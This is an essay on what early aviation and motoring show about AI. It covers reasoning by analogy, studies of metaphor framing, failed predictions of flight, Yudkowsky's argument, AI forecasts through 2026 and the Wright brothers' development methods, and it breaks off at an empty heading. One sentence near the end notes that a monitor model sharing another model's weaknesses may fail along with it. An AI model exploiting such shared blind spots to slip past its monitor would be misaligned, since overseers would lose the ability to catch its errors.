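# Early Aviation and Early Motoring as Comparisons for AI: What They Show About How Fast New Machines Mature

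## What a historical comparison claims, and the two histories in outline

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on the early history of the aeroplane and the motor car. Both machines were unreliable and dangerous at first, and both became ordinary transport within a lifetime. Writers on AI use these histories to judge how far today's systems have come and how fast they will spread. They also use them to argue about whether engineers can make a machine safe before it exists, and when governments should start writing rules for it.

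People use the history of the car alone to argue both for and against early regulation of AI. Opponents cite Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, as a case of lawmakers holding back a machine they did not understand. Supporters cite the United States, where Congress gave no agency general power over the safety of new cars until 1966, after more than a million Americans had died on the roads. Both sides have their dates right, but choosing between them requires knowing why each policy had the effects it had and whether the same causes are at work in AI.

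### The parts of an argument from analogy

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes its two premises, that a source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target also has that feature, or a similar one. In comparisons of AI with older machines, the source is the historical technology, such as the aeroplane, and the target is AI.

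The number of similarities is a poor guide to the strength of an argument by comparison. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well carry living creatures. The resemblances he listed were accurate, but he had no reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis makes a planet habitable.

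In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a test for arguments from analogy. She wrote an analogy as a table with a column for each case. Each row shows a similarity between the cases, and each column shows the relations within one case. Hesse required the relations within a column to be causal, so the features the cases share must help produce the feature that the argument carries over from the source case to the target. She added that the argument fails if the target is already known to lack one of the source's essential properties or causes.

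Her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because points attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory and lightning matched that fluid in twelve other respects. He knew of no cause linking those twelve properties to the thirteenth. Partly to allow for such cases, the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a looser version in 2010. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or not, between the shared features and the conclusion. It also rules out any critical disanalogy, meaning a difference between the cases that breaks that particular connection. Franklin could rely on a strong correlation, but people who reason from the history of flight mostly cannot, because the aeroplane was invented only once. A single case shows no correlation, so an argument from it has to rest on knowing what caused what.

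To see how the test works, suppose someone argues that AI models should pass an exam before release because learner drivers have to pass one before driving alone.

| | Source case: learner drivers | Target case: AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Bad ones can injure strangers | Bad ones can injure strangers |
| Shared feature | Ability varies, and buyers or passengers can't easily judge it | The same |
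| Connection | The test resembles everyday driving, so a pass predicts conduct on the road | Does a pass predict conduct in use? |
| Conclusion | An exam keeps some dangerous drivers off the road | An exam would keep some dangerous models off the market |

Most differences a critic could list between a learner driver and a model don't affect the argument. A model has no eyesight to check, for example, but the argument doesn't depend on eyesight. One difference helps the advocate, because an examiner can put the same model through a million trials overnight, while a learner gets one drive of well under an hour. The difference in the third row damages the argument. Customers put a general-purpose model to uses that no examiner thought of trying, and a model might behave well under examination and badly afterwards. If so, passing the exam doesn't predict good behaviour, however many similarities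 there are. The advocate can still make a narrower claim, say about models sold for a single task, where the exam can look like the job. The critic and the advocate would then disagree about how well tests predict behaviour, which they can measure.

Differences can also strengthen an analogy in real science. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has led some scientists to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mars 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate for life than Mars today, even though it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold works against life.

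Even a sound analogy usually supports only a modest conclusion. It may show only that an idea deserves investigation, not that it is probably true. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." Many people who compare AI with aeroplanes claim more, and state a forecast or a policy as though the history were itself the experiment.

A comparison may be useful even without a close resemblance. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, argues this in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often dismiss that comparison because a bomb is a narrow military device and AI has uses everywhere. Hatz replies that writers still borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which policies would fail for AI,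 and find precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound too radical to discuss. This seems right, and the same goes for aviation, which Hatz names as another common comparison. But it defends analogies only as a source of ideas. Someone who says that AI *will* follow the path of the aeroplane, or that a rule which worked for cars will work for AI, still needs to show the causal link.

### Other comparisons for AI, and where they enter policy

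Aeroplanes and cars compete with a crowd of other images. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law, collected 55 of them for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them into five groups:

- **Essence**, or what AI is: a black box, a brain, an alien, a trick.
- **Operation**, or how it works: an autonomous system, an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids".
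- **Relation**, or how people stand towards it: a tool, an animal, a slave, a frontier.
- **Function**, or what people use it for: a companion, a judge, a weapon, a new electricity.
- **Impact**, or its side effects: a pollutant, a source of unexpected risks, a possible cause of global catastrophe.

Maas has no separate entry for the aeroplane or the car. The nearest is the internal combustion engine, which Maas groups with electricity and fire as a technology that enables many others. People who compare AI to such a technology tend to discuss productivity and inequality, while those who compare it to a weapon discuss proliferation and the laws of war.

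Maas traces the influence of such images through five stages. The first is invention. By one account he cites, engineers and investors in the early 2000s stuck with electric vehicles even after General Motors cancelled its electric model, partly because they had come to think of the car as a "computer on wheels". Second, images affect which academic fields study a technology. Third, they help decide which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners who stressed the visible injuries from blinding lasers and landmines helped get both banned, but had less success with "killer robots". The fourth stage is the drafting of policy, where officials who treat AI as a product will turn to product-safety law and may overlook risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

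The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others answered that the programs are more like an art inspector who measures every picture. A judge who accepts the inspector comparison may find no infringement, even though a judge who accepts the collage comparison will see copying in the same program.

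Maas doesn't rank the 55 metaphors, and he holds that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for a label, but a historical argument can be wrong if its history is inaccurate or if a cause it draws from the earlier case doesn't apply to AI.

### Whether comparisons change people's minds

Much of the belief that metaphors are powerful comes from a set of experiments about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. In the beast group, 74% proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56% in the virus group. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence. In a second experiment, the two versions differed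 by a single word, and the gap was nearly the same, 71% to 54%.

Later experiments did not reproduce this result. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four follow-ups, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The researchers added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem"), and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. The metaphor made no difference. Readers moved towards enforcement whichever version they saw, apparently because they had just read about crime. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a slight effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one, and still found none.

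Research on AI suggests the same. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Most read neutral explanatory articles, either in human-like wording (models that "think" and "make decisions") or in a version edited to remove it. The evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. A separate group of 97 read articles warning that AI could cause catastrophe. Their view of AI's effect on society worsened sharply, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, but that shift is harder to trust because the questions on that topic were different before and after the reading.

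Wording may still matter for people who know little about a technology. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about a medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice. On average, students blamed the chatbot almost equally whether the text presented it as an agent (50 points out of 100) or as an instrument (49). But students with little experience of AI blamed it more when it was presented as an agent. That finding needs to be replicated because the study had so few participants.

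A historical comparison is more like an argument than a choice of verb, and there is better evidence that arguments have an effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a national survey experiment in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. The closest match to a historical comparison comes from foreign policy, where leaders often invoke the Munich agreement of 1938. *Another Munich crisis?*, in The Strategist, reports a study in which appeals to historical analogy raised public support for a proposed action by about 7 percent, which is enough to matter in a close debate but far from enough to settle it.

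Surveys also show that the metaphors people choose for AI are correlated with their attitudes towards it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, analysed 11,790 metaphors from the American public. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human-likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. But people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the result doesn't show whether the metaphor or the attitude came first.

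### Performance, safety and adoption

Comparisons of AI with older machines are often about how "mature" AI is, a word that covers three separate measures. Performance is how well a machine does its job, which for an aeroplane includes speed and range. Safety is how rarely it harms people, which engineers often express as a fatality rate, such as deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Adoption is how widely a technology has spread among the people who could use it.

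A machine can be far ahead on one of these and far behind on another. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that entered service in 1976, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, faster than any airliner flying today. Yet only two airlines flew it regularly, with fourteen aircraft between them. Because adoption was so low, there was too little flying experience to know how safe Concorde was. It went more than 24 years without a fatal accident, and then one crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people. The fleet had made so few flights that this single crash gave it one of the worst fatal-accident rates of any jet airliner.

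In 1965, by contrast, most American households owned a car, and car deaths per mile were roughly four times the recent rate. So when someone says that AI is still at the stage of the early aeroplane, they could mean that it performs poorly, that it is dangerous, or that few people rely on it yet. Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the other two.

### Dates

| Year | Aviation |
|---|---|
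| 1903 | Wilbur and Orville Wright make the first sustained, controlled powered flights |
| 1908 | The Wrights fly before the public; Thomas Selfridge becomes the first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash |
| 1914 | The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane opens in Florida |
| 1926 | The US Air Commerce Act brings in federal rules for pilots and aircraft |
| 1939 | The first turbojet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flies |
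| 1944 | Jet fighters enter service; 52 states sign the Chicago Convention on civil aviation |
| 1952 | The British de Havilland Comet carries the first fare-paying jet passengers |
| 1958 | Jet airliners begin transatlantic service; Congress creates the Federal Aviation Agency |

| Year | Motoring |
|---|---|
| 1865 | The British Parliament passes the Red Flag Act |
| 1886 | Carl Benz applies for a patent on his petrol-driven three-wheeler |
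| 1896 | Parliament frees light motor vehicles from the rule about a person walking ahead |
| 1899 | An electric taxi strikes Henry Bliss in New York, the first recorded US motoring death |
| 1908 | Ford begins selling the Model T |
| 1966 | Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act |

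## The failed predictions made before the first flight

In the years just before the Wright brothers flew, several well-informed people, including Wilbur Wright, said that powered flight was impossible or very far off. Writers on AI cite these mistakes in response to confident claims that human-level AI is decades away. How much the mistakes count against today's sceptics depends on why each person was wrong and how many other sceptics were right.

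### A million years, from the evolution of birds

In October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a flying machine that fell into the Potomac River. The New York Times mocked him on 9 October in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine "in from one million to ten million years", but the Wrights flew 69 days later.

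The writer based the figure on the evolution of birds, supposing that nature needs a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, and ten thousand years if the bird starts with no wings. The writer argued that a machine would take longer, because a bird helps the process by trying to fly, while wood and canvas are passive. The writer then multiplied both numbers by a thousand, without explaining the choice of a thousand.

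This was more a joke at Langley's expense than a forecast, but it is also an argument from analogy, and it fails Hesse's causal test. Evolution is slow because each small change has to wait for a new generation, while an engineer can rebuild a wing in a week. The writer identified what was missing, a creature that wants to fly and keeps trying, but overlooked the people who were doing that.

The editorial also made a better point, that real materials never quite match the calculations and a flying machine tolerates less error than most machines do. Langley's design was bad. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, from a project that collects mistaken fears about new technology, concedes that the machine barely flew even after another engineer redesigned it years later. So the editorial was right about the most famous project but wrong to treat it as the whole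 field.

### Newcomb's proof

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of his day, argued much more carefully. He published an article on flying machines in The Independent on 22 October 1903 and reworked it for his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). His main argument was that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area by only four. This halves the ratio of wing area to weight, so at some size the machine can no longer lift itself. Newcomb imagined a machine that was small enough to fit in a watch case and could carry a button, but he doubted that any machine big enough for a person would fall below the size limit.

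In symbols, a machine of length L weighs aL³ and its wings can support bL², so it can fly only if L is no greater than b/a. The algebra is right, but a and b aren't fixed. A lighter structure lowers a, and flying faster raises b because lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a machine of twice the scale needs only about 41% more speed to hold itself up. Newcomb had explained earlier in the same chapter that a plane moving fast enough could bear any weight. But extra speed takes an engine powerful for its weight, and he was thinking of steam and electricity, whereas the Wrights used petrol. He also admitted, in reply to Alexander Graham Bell, that his law held only for machines built to the same design.

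He also worried about landing. Speed alone keeps an aeroplane up, so he thought that a pilot who slowed down would fall and that any engine failure would be fatal. By then the Wrights had spent three seasons landing gliders, which have no engine.

Newcomb said that nobody could fly long distances with known materials, machinery and forces, though people often remember him as saying that humans would never fly. He called the proof of this as complete as a proof of any physical fact could be. He wanted "a great discovery, not a great invention". In 1903, according to Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that people would discover the natural forces needed to fly between continents in the twentieth century. In the book he weakened this to "not impossible", although by then the Wrights had flown 24 miles in a single flight. Few people believed the reports, and Harper's Magazine's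 *They Wouldn't Believe* (1955) gives Newcomb's authority as one of the reasons.

Some critics of today's AI similarly claim that current methods cannot reach human level without a new discovery. They may be right. Newcomb's mistake was to rule out every design based only on the ones he had considered, and a critic of AI who offers a proof should check it for the same mistake.

### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

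The brothers tested their second glider in North Carolina in the summer of 1901. They made a glide of 389 feet, which they believed was a record, but the wings gave much less lift than their calculations had promised. They went home thinking that they had failed, and at about that time Wilbur told Orville how long he thought human flight would take. Three versions of the remark survive:

- **Fifty years.** Great Aviation Quotes traces this to a speech that Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. He added that the mistake had put him off prediction for good.
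- **Not in our lifetime.** Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes a written account by Wilbur in which he recalls predicting that men would fly some day, but not while he and Orville were alive.
- **A thousand years.** This is Orville's memory of what his brother said. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints it beside the lifetime version, and credits each brother with his own. Time gives it as Wilbur's own words and leaves Orville out.

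None of these versions dates from 1901. The earliest dated one is the Paris speech, given seven years later. Still, the first two both come from Wilbur, and they agree, since he was 34 in 1901 and would have been 84 fifty years later. The thousand years is probably an exaggeration, either Wilbur's at the time or Orville's later.

The remark also seems to have reflected a passing mood. In May 1900 Wilbur had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", a letter that Today in Science History also quotes. After the bad summer the brothers nearly gave up, but they went back to work when Chanute invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers.

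### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, used the fifty-year version in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and expected to start once AGI was clearly close.

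The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish, and argues that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He thought AGI would never have such an alarm, because people would always be able to argue about the signs.

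He then used history to argue against the idea that experts would know when a breakthrough was near. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright predicted that flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one himself. If the people who made the breakthrough didn't expect it, people who knew less were unlikely to. Yudkowsky's point was that an expert who can't yet see how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. He was not claiming that a breakthrough usually comes two years after an expert predicts it will take fifty.

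He also thought AI researchers were reporting how hard their work felt. Frontier research always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy. Yet he estimated that one graduate student could now do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He cited a survey of 352 researchers whose answers depended heavily on the wording. Those asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it happening within 121 years, while those asked about every *task* gave even odds within 44 years.

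At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one predicted that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new system reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky thought the panellist was probably getting nervous. But the prediction held, as the best systems were still at around 70% when the two years ran out. They passed 90% later in 2019.

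### How much a feeling of distance tells us

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how often experts feel that a breakthrough is far away when it is near, and how often they feel that way when it really is far off. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years before hearing from the experts, and that experts say "decades" in 95% of the cases where a breakthrough is far off and 60% of the cases where it is near. Hearing them say "decades" should then lower the estimate to about 14%. If they said it 95% of the time in both cases, the estimate would stay at 20%.

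The figures are made up to illustrate what can't be learned from the anecdotes. The cases of Wilbur Wright and Fermi prove that some experts think a breakthrough is far away when it is close. Two cases are too few to tell whether this happens 10% of the time or 95%, and the strength of Yudkowsky's argument depends on how often it does.

Longer collections of errors don't supply it. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, for instance, includes both the 1903 editorial and Wilbur's remark. Suppose someone compiled a similar list for two fields of technology. In each field, 1,000 sceptics had said "not within twenty years", and one in ten of those who were wrong became famous for it.

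| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics who were right | 950 | 500 |
| Sceptics who were wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Chance that a given sceptic was wrong | 5% | 50% |
| Errors famous enough to quote | 5 | 50 |
| Entries in a list of "five bad predictions" | 5 | 5 |

Both lists show that sceptics, even eminent ones, are sometimes wrong. The lists look alike, even though a sceptic in Field B was ten times as likely to be wrong. To tell the fields apart, a reader would need to know how many sceptics there were in total, or at least how many famous errors the compiler left out. Judging from the remembered cases alone is survivorship bias. Someone who said in 1843 that nobody would fly an aeroplane within fifty years was right, but people don't collect sceptical predictions that came true.

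Optimists also made famous errors. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1940 Henry Ford promised that a cross between a car and an aeroplane was coming. In the 1960s airlines reserved more than 100 of the supersonic airliners that Boeing was planning, but Boeing never finished one. Some optimists about flight correctly predicted when it would come but were wrong about who would achieve it first. The University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time* describes an aeronautics journal from just before the first flight that followed Langley's work closely, while the Wrights worked almost unnoticed.

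Wilbur's remark is a good reply to someone who says that AGI *cannot* be near because it feels far off, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near. Yudkowsky's practical conclusion doesn't depend on such evidence, because if preparation takes ten years and there is even a 20% chance that AGI arrives sooner, waiting for a clear sign is a serious risk.

### The record of AI forecasts

A fairer test is to have people answer the same questions in advance and then score every answer. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for roughly 18 months of AI progress, partly with forecasts from a standing panel. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In 2025 he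 expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year.

The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A 2025 expert panel described by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) came closer. Its most optimistic quarter gave 81% odds that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and its least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

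Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The forecasts that failed are less independent than they look, because one burst of faster progress could make many of them wrong at once. They show that most people underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve in this period, but that doesn't mean people will underestimate it in the next.

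Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early. Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades prominent predictions, reports a worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted four as misses, including a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. For that one company, the forecast was only slightly late. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, its 20% success rate, like a list of famous pessimists, is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

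These insiders were unlike Wilbur Wright, who was closer to success than he thought. Money may be part of the reason, since an AI company gains from sounding optimistic and Wilbur had no investors to impress. Measurement matters too. Wilbur was pessimistic because of lift figures he couldn't explain, and he couldn't know how long it would take to correct them, whereas AI forecasters have years of benchmark scores. Todd blames his own errors partly on doubting that a recent, faster trend would last. His forecasts would have been better if he had extended that trend, which suggests that AI progress has lately been easier to forecast than Yudkowsky expected.

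### The forecasts of November 2026

In early 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group publicly grades its own predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that point the group expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

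On 5 November the research group METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Eli Lifland's own median estimate had been about 2030. Later that month, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

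The size of the surprise supports Yudkowsky. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The forecasters had a detailed mathematical model and already expected AGI much sooner than most experts did.

The new forecast deserves some of the same doubt. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He worries that some people are overreacting, and also thinks that they should have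 shortened their timelines months earlier, based on evidence that was already public.

Naam raises a deeper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing figures from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Both sides could be right about the facts, because METR's estimate relies on well-specified tests and Naam looks at messy everyday work. They disagree about which kind of work is the better guide to automating research.

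Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement, in which informed people read the same signs differently. But unlike Wilbur in 1901, the forecasters have written down a definition and a date. By their definition, an automated researcher exists when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep its AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. If no company has reached that point by the end of 2027, and none has deliberately slowed down, the forecast will have failed, as Herbert Simon's did.

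## How the Wright brothers worked, compared with AI development

Wilbur made his gloomy forecast of 1901 partway through a careful research programme, and writers on AI draw lessons from both. They use the programme to argue that developers should build safety in from the start, that AI will advance slowly wherever feedback is slow, and that a thinking machine need not copy the human mind. All of these arguments depend on what the brothers did and in what order.

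### Control before power

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made many successful flights in gliders, which he balanced by swinging his body. In the summer of 1896 he lost control of one, fell and broke his neck. The Wrights, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, read about it in the news. *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of the brothers' own accounts, dates their serious interest in flying from Lilienthal's death.

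The Wright brothers thought Lilienthal had practised too little. They estimated that he had spent about five hours in the air over five years, and nobody would think a cyclist safe in a crowded city street after so little practice. But more practice in a glider also meant more chances to die. Wilbur raised this problem in a May 1900 letter to Octave Chanute, published as *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900). The British experimenter Percy Pilcher, who had died in a crash, had used horses to tow his glider, and Wilbur objected that a pilot might not survive long enough to learn how to avoid accidents. Wilbur proposed to hang his machine from a 150-foot tower by a counterweighted rope, which would break a fall and let him practise "by the hour instead of by the second".

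The brothers divided earlier experimenters into those who concentrated on power, such as Langley, and those who concentrated on gliding, such as Lilienthal. They favored gliding, partly because they thought it wasteful to put expensive machinery on wings that nobody could control. Wilbur believed that others had already half solved the problems of wings and engines, and that balance and steering remained to be solved.

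Lilienthal balanced his gliders by shifting his weight, which limited the gusts he could correct for. A pilot weighs the same in any wind and can only lean so far, while the force of a gust grows with wing area and the square of the wind speed, so doubling the wind speed tips the machine four times as hard. The Wrights let the pilot twist the wings instead, so that one end met the air at a steeper angle and rose. Because the wind supplied the correcting force, that force also grew with the square of the wind speed.

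### Kites, gliders and the wind tunnel

In 1900 the brothers took their first glider to Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, which had strong winds and soft sand. They planned to fly it on a rope with a man aboard, but it lifted so poorly that it needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour to carry anyone. They mostly flew it empty and worked the controls from the ground with cords. Then they made about a dozen low glides down a sandhill. In all, they got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had hoped for.

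The kite tests gave the Wrights partly misplaced confidence in the controls. In free glides in 1901, the wing set at the steeper angle sometimes sank, and the machine turned the wrong way. The steeper wing met more resistance and slowed down, and it lost more lift from slowing than it gained from the angle. A kite on a rope has no forward speed to lose, which is presumably why the fault hadn't shown up earlier. A fixed fin at the back made the glider even more dangerous. They fixed the problem by adding a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings.

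The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift predicted by the published tables. To find out why, the brothers went back to Dayton and built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long in which a fan blew air over miniature metal wings. The National Park Service's *Wright Brothers National Memorial* reports that they tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, most of those tests served to check and improve the tunnel, and NASA counts only about 30 designs in the detailed experiments, which changed one feature at a time. In their own account, the Wrights mention tables for nearly 50 surfaces, each measured at angles from zero to 45 degrees in steps of two and a half degrees, for a total of roughly 900 readings.

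One result looked so wrong that the Wrights nearly stopped trusting their wind tunnel. The pressure on a flat square seemed to be greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to everyone else's measurements. To check, they made a weather vane from two flat plates set 80 degrees apart. Instead of pointing straight into the wind, the vane swung aside until one plate stood at about 30 degrees and the other at about 50, as the tunnel measurements had predicted.

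The brothers used the new figures to design their 1902 glider and made nearly 1,000 glides in two months, some against a wind of 36 miles an hour. They turned to the engine only after that. They couldn't buy a suitable one, so they built one with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it running on a test block within six weeks of starting the design. They mounted it to one side of the pilot so that it couldn't fall on him in a headfirst plunge. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

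Even then they hadn't solved the problem of control. In 1904 the machine sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, although he could have righted it at once in straight flight. They didn't fully solve this until September 1905, nearly two years after adding the engine.

### Langley's programme

Langley had reason to be confident, because in 1896 two of his unpiloted steam-powered models flew 3,300 and 4,200 feet over the Potomac. He then set out to build a similar machine big enough to carry a man. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* says his team spent five years on the engine, which was far better than the Wrights'.

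| | Langley | The Wrights |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly a $50,000 government grant | Their own, from the bicycle business |
| Engine | 52 horsepower | About 12 horsepower |
| Balance | The machine rights itself | The pilot corrects it |
| Earlier tests | Small models with nobody aboard | Full-size gliders |
| Pilot's flying experience | None | Three seasons of gliding |

Langley worked on stability as well as power, so it isn't quite fair to him to present this as a contest between power and control, as some writers do. *Balancing the Aerodrome* explains that he thought no pilot could correct for gusts by hand, so he gave the machine V-shaped wings and a sprung tail to level it automatically. The idea was reasonable, and most later airliners have had a good deal of built-in stability.

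After the failure in October 1903, Langley's team repaired the machine and tried again on 8 December. The wings snapped, and the pilot, Charles Manly, nearly drowned. Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator, says in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that Langley had simply enlarged his models without allowing for the greater loads. The geometry is the same as in Newcomb's argument. A copy four times as long weighs 64 times as much, but the cross-section of each beam is only 16 times as large, so every square inch carries four times the load. The machine broke before anyone could find out whether it balanced. Langley had tested his design on small models, but those tests couldn't show whether the full-size machine would hold together.

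### The death of Thomas Selfridge

In September 1908 Orville was demonstrating a Wright machine to the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia, under a contract that required it to carry two people. Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) follows the Army's investigation. On 17 September Orville fitted new propellers, about four inches longer than the old ones, to prepare for a speed trial. He then took up Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge as a passenger. After about four minutes he heard a clicking behind him, a piece of propeller flew off, and the machine crashed. Selfridge died that evening. Orville broke a thigh and several ribs.

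The investigators concluded that a vibrating propeller had hit a wire that braced the rear rudder and torn it loose. The rudder fell sideways, and the air pushed the tail up and the nose down. Wilbur examined the wreck and thought the vibration began when one propeller split. He said the split had only triggered the accident, which he blamed on the uncontrollable tail. The brothers made stronger propellers and braced their supports to keep the blades away from the wires. In July 1909 Orville passed the Army's trials.

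This flight was unusual by the brothers' earlier standards because it combined a new part, a passenger, hard ground and a watching crowd. Wilbur had once written that if a pilot had proper control, a motor failure would mean only a slow descent and a safe landing. The Army's contract also called for a way to descend safely if the machinery failed. But when the propeller broke, it disabled the controls too. A backup is useful only if it still works after the failure it is meant to handle. When an AI company uses one model to monitor another with the same weaknesses, whatever causes the first to fail may also cause the monitor to fail.

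### Building safety into development

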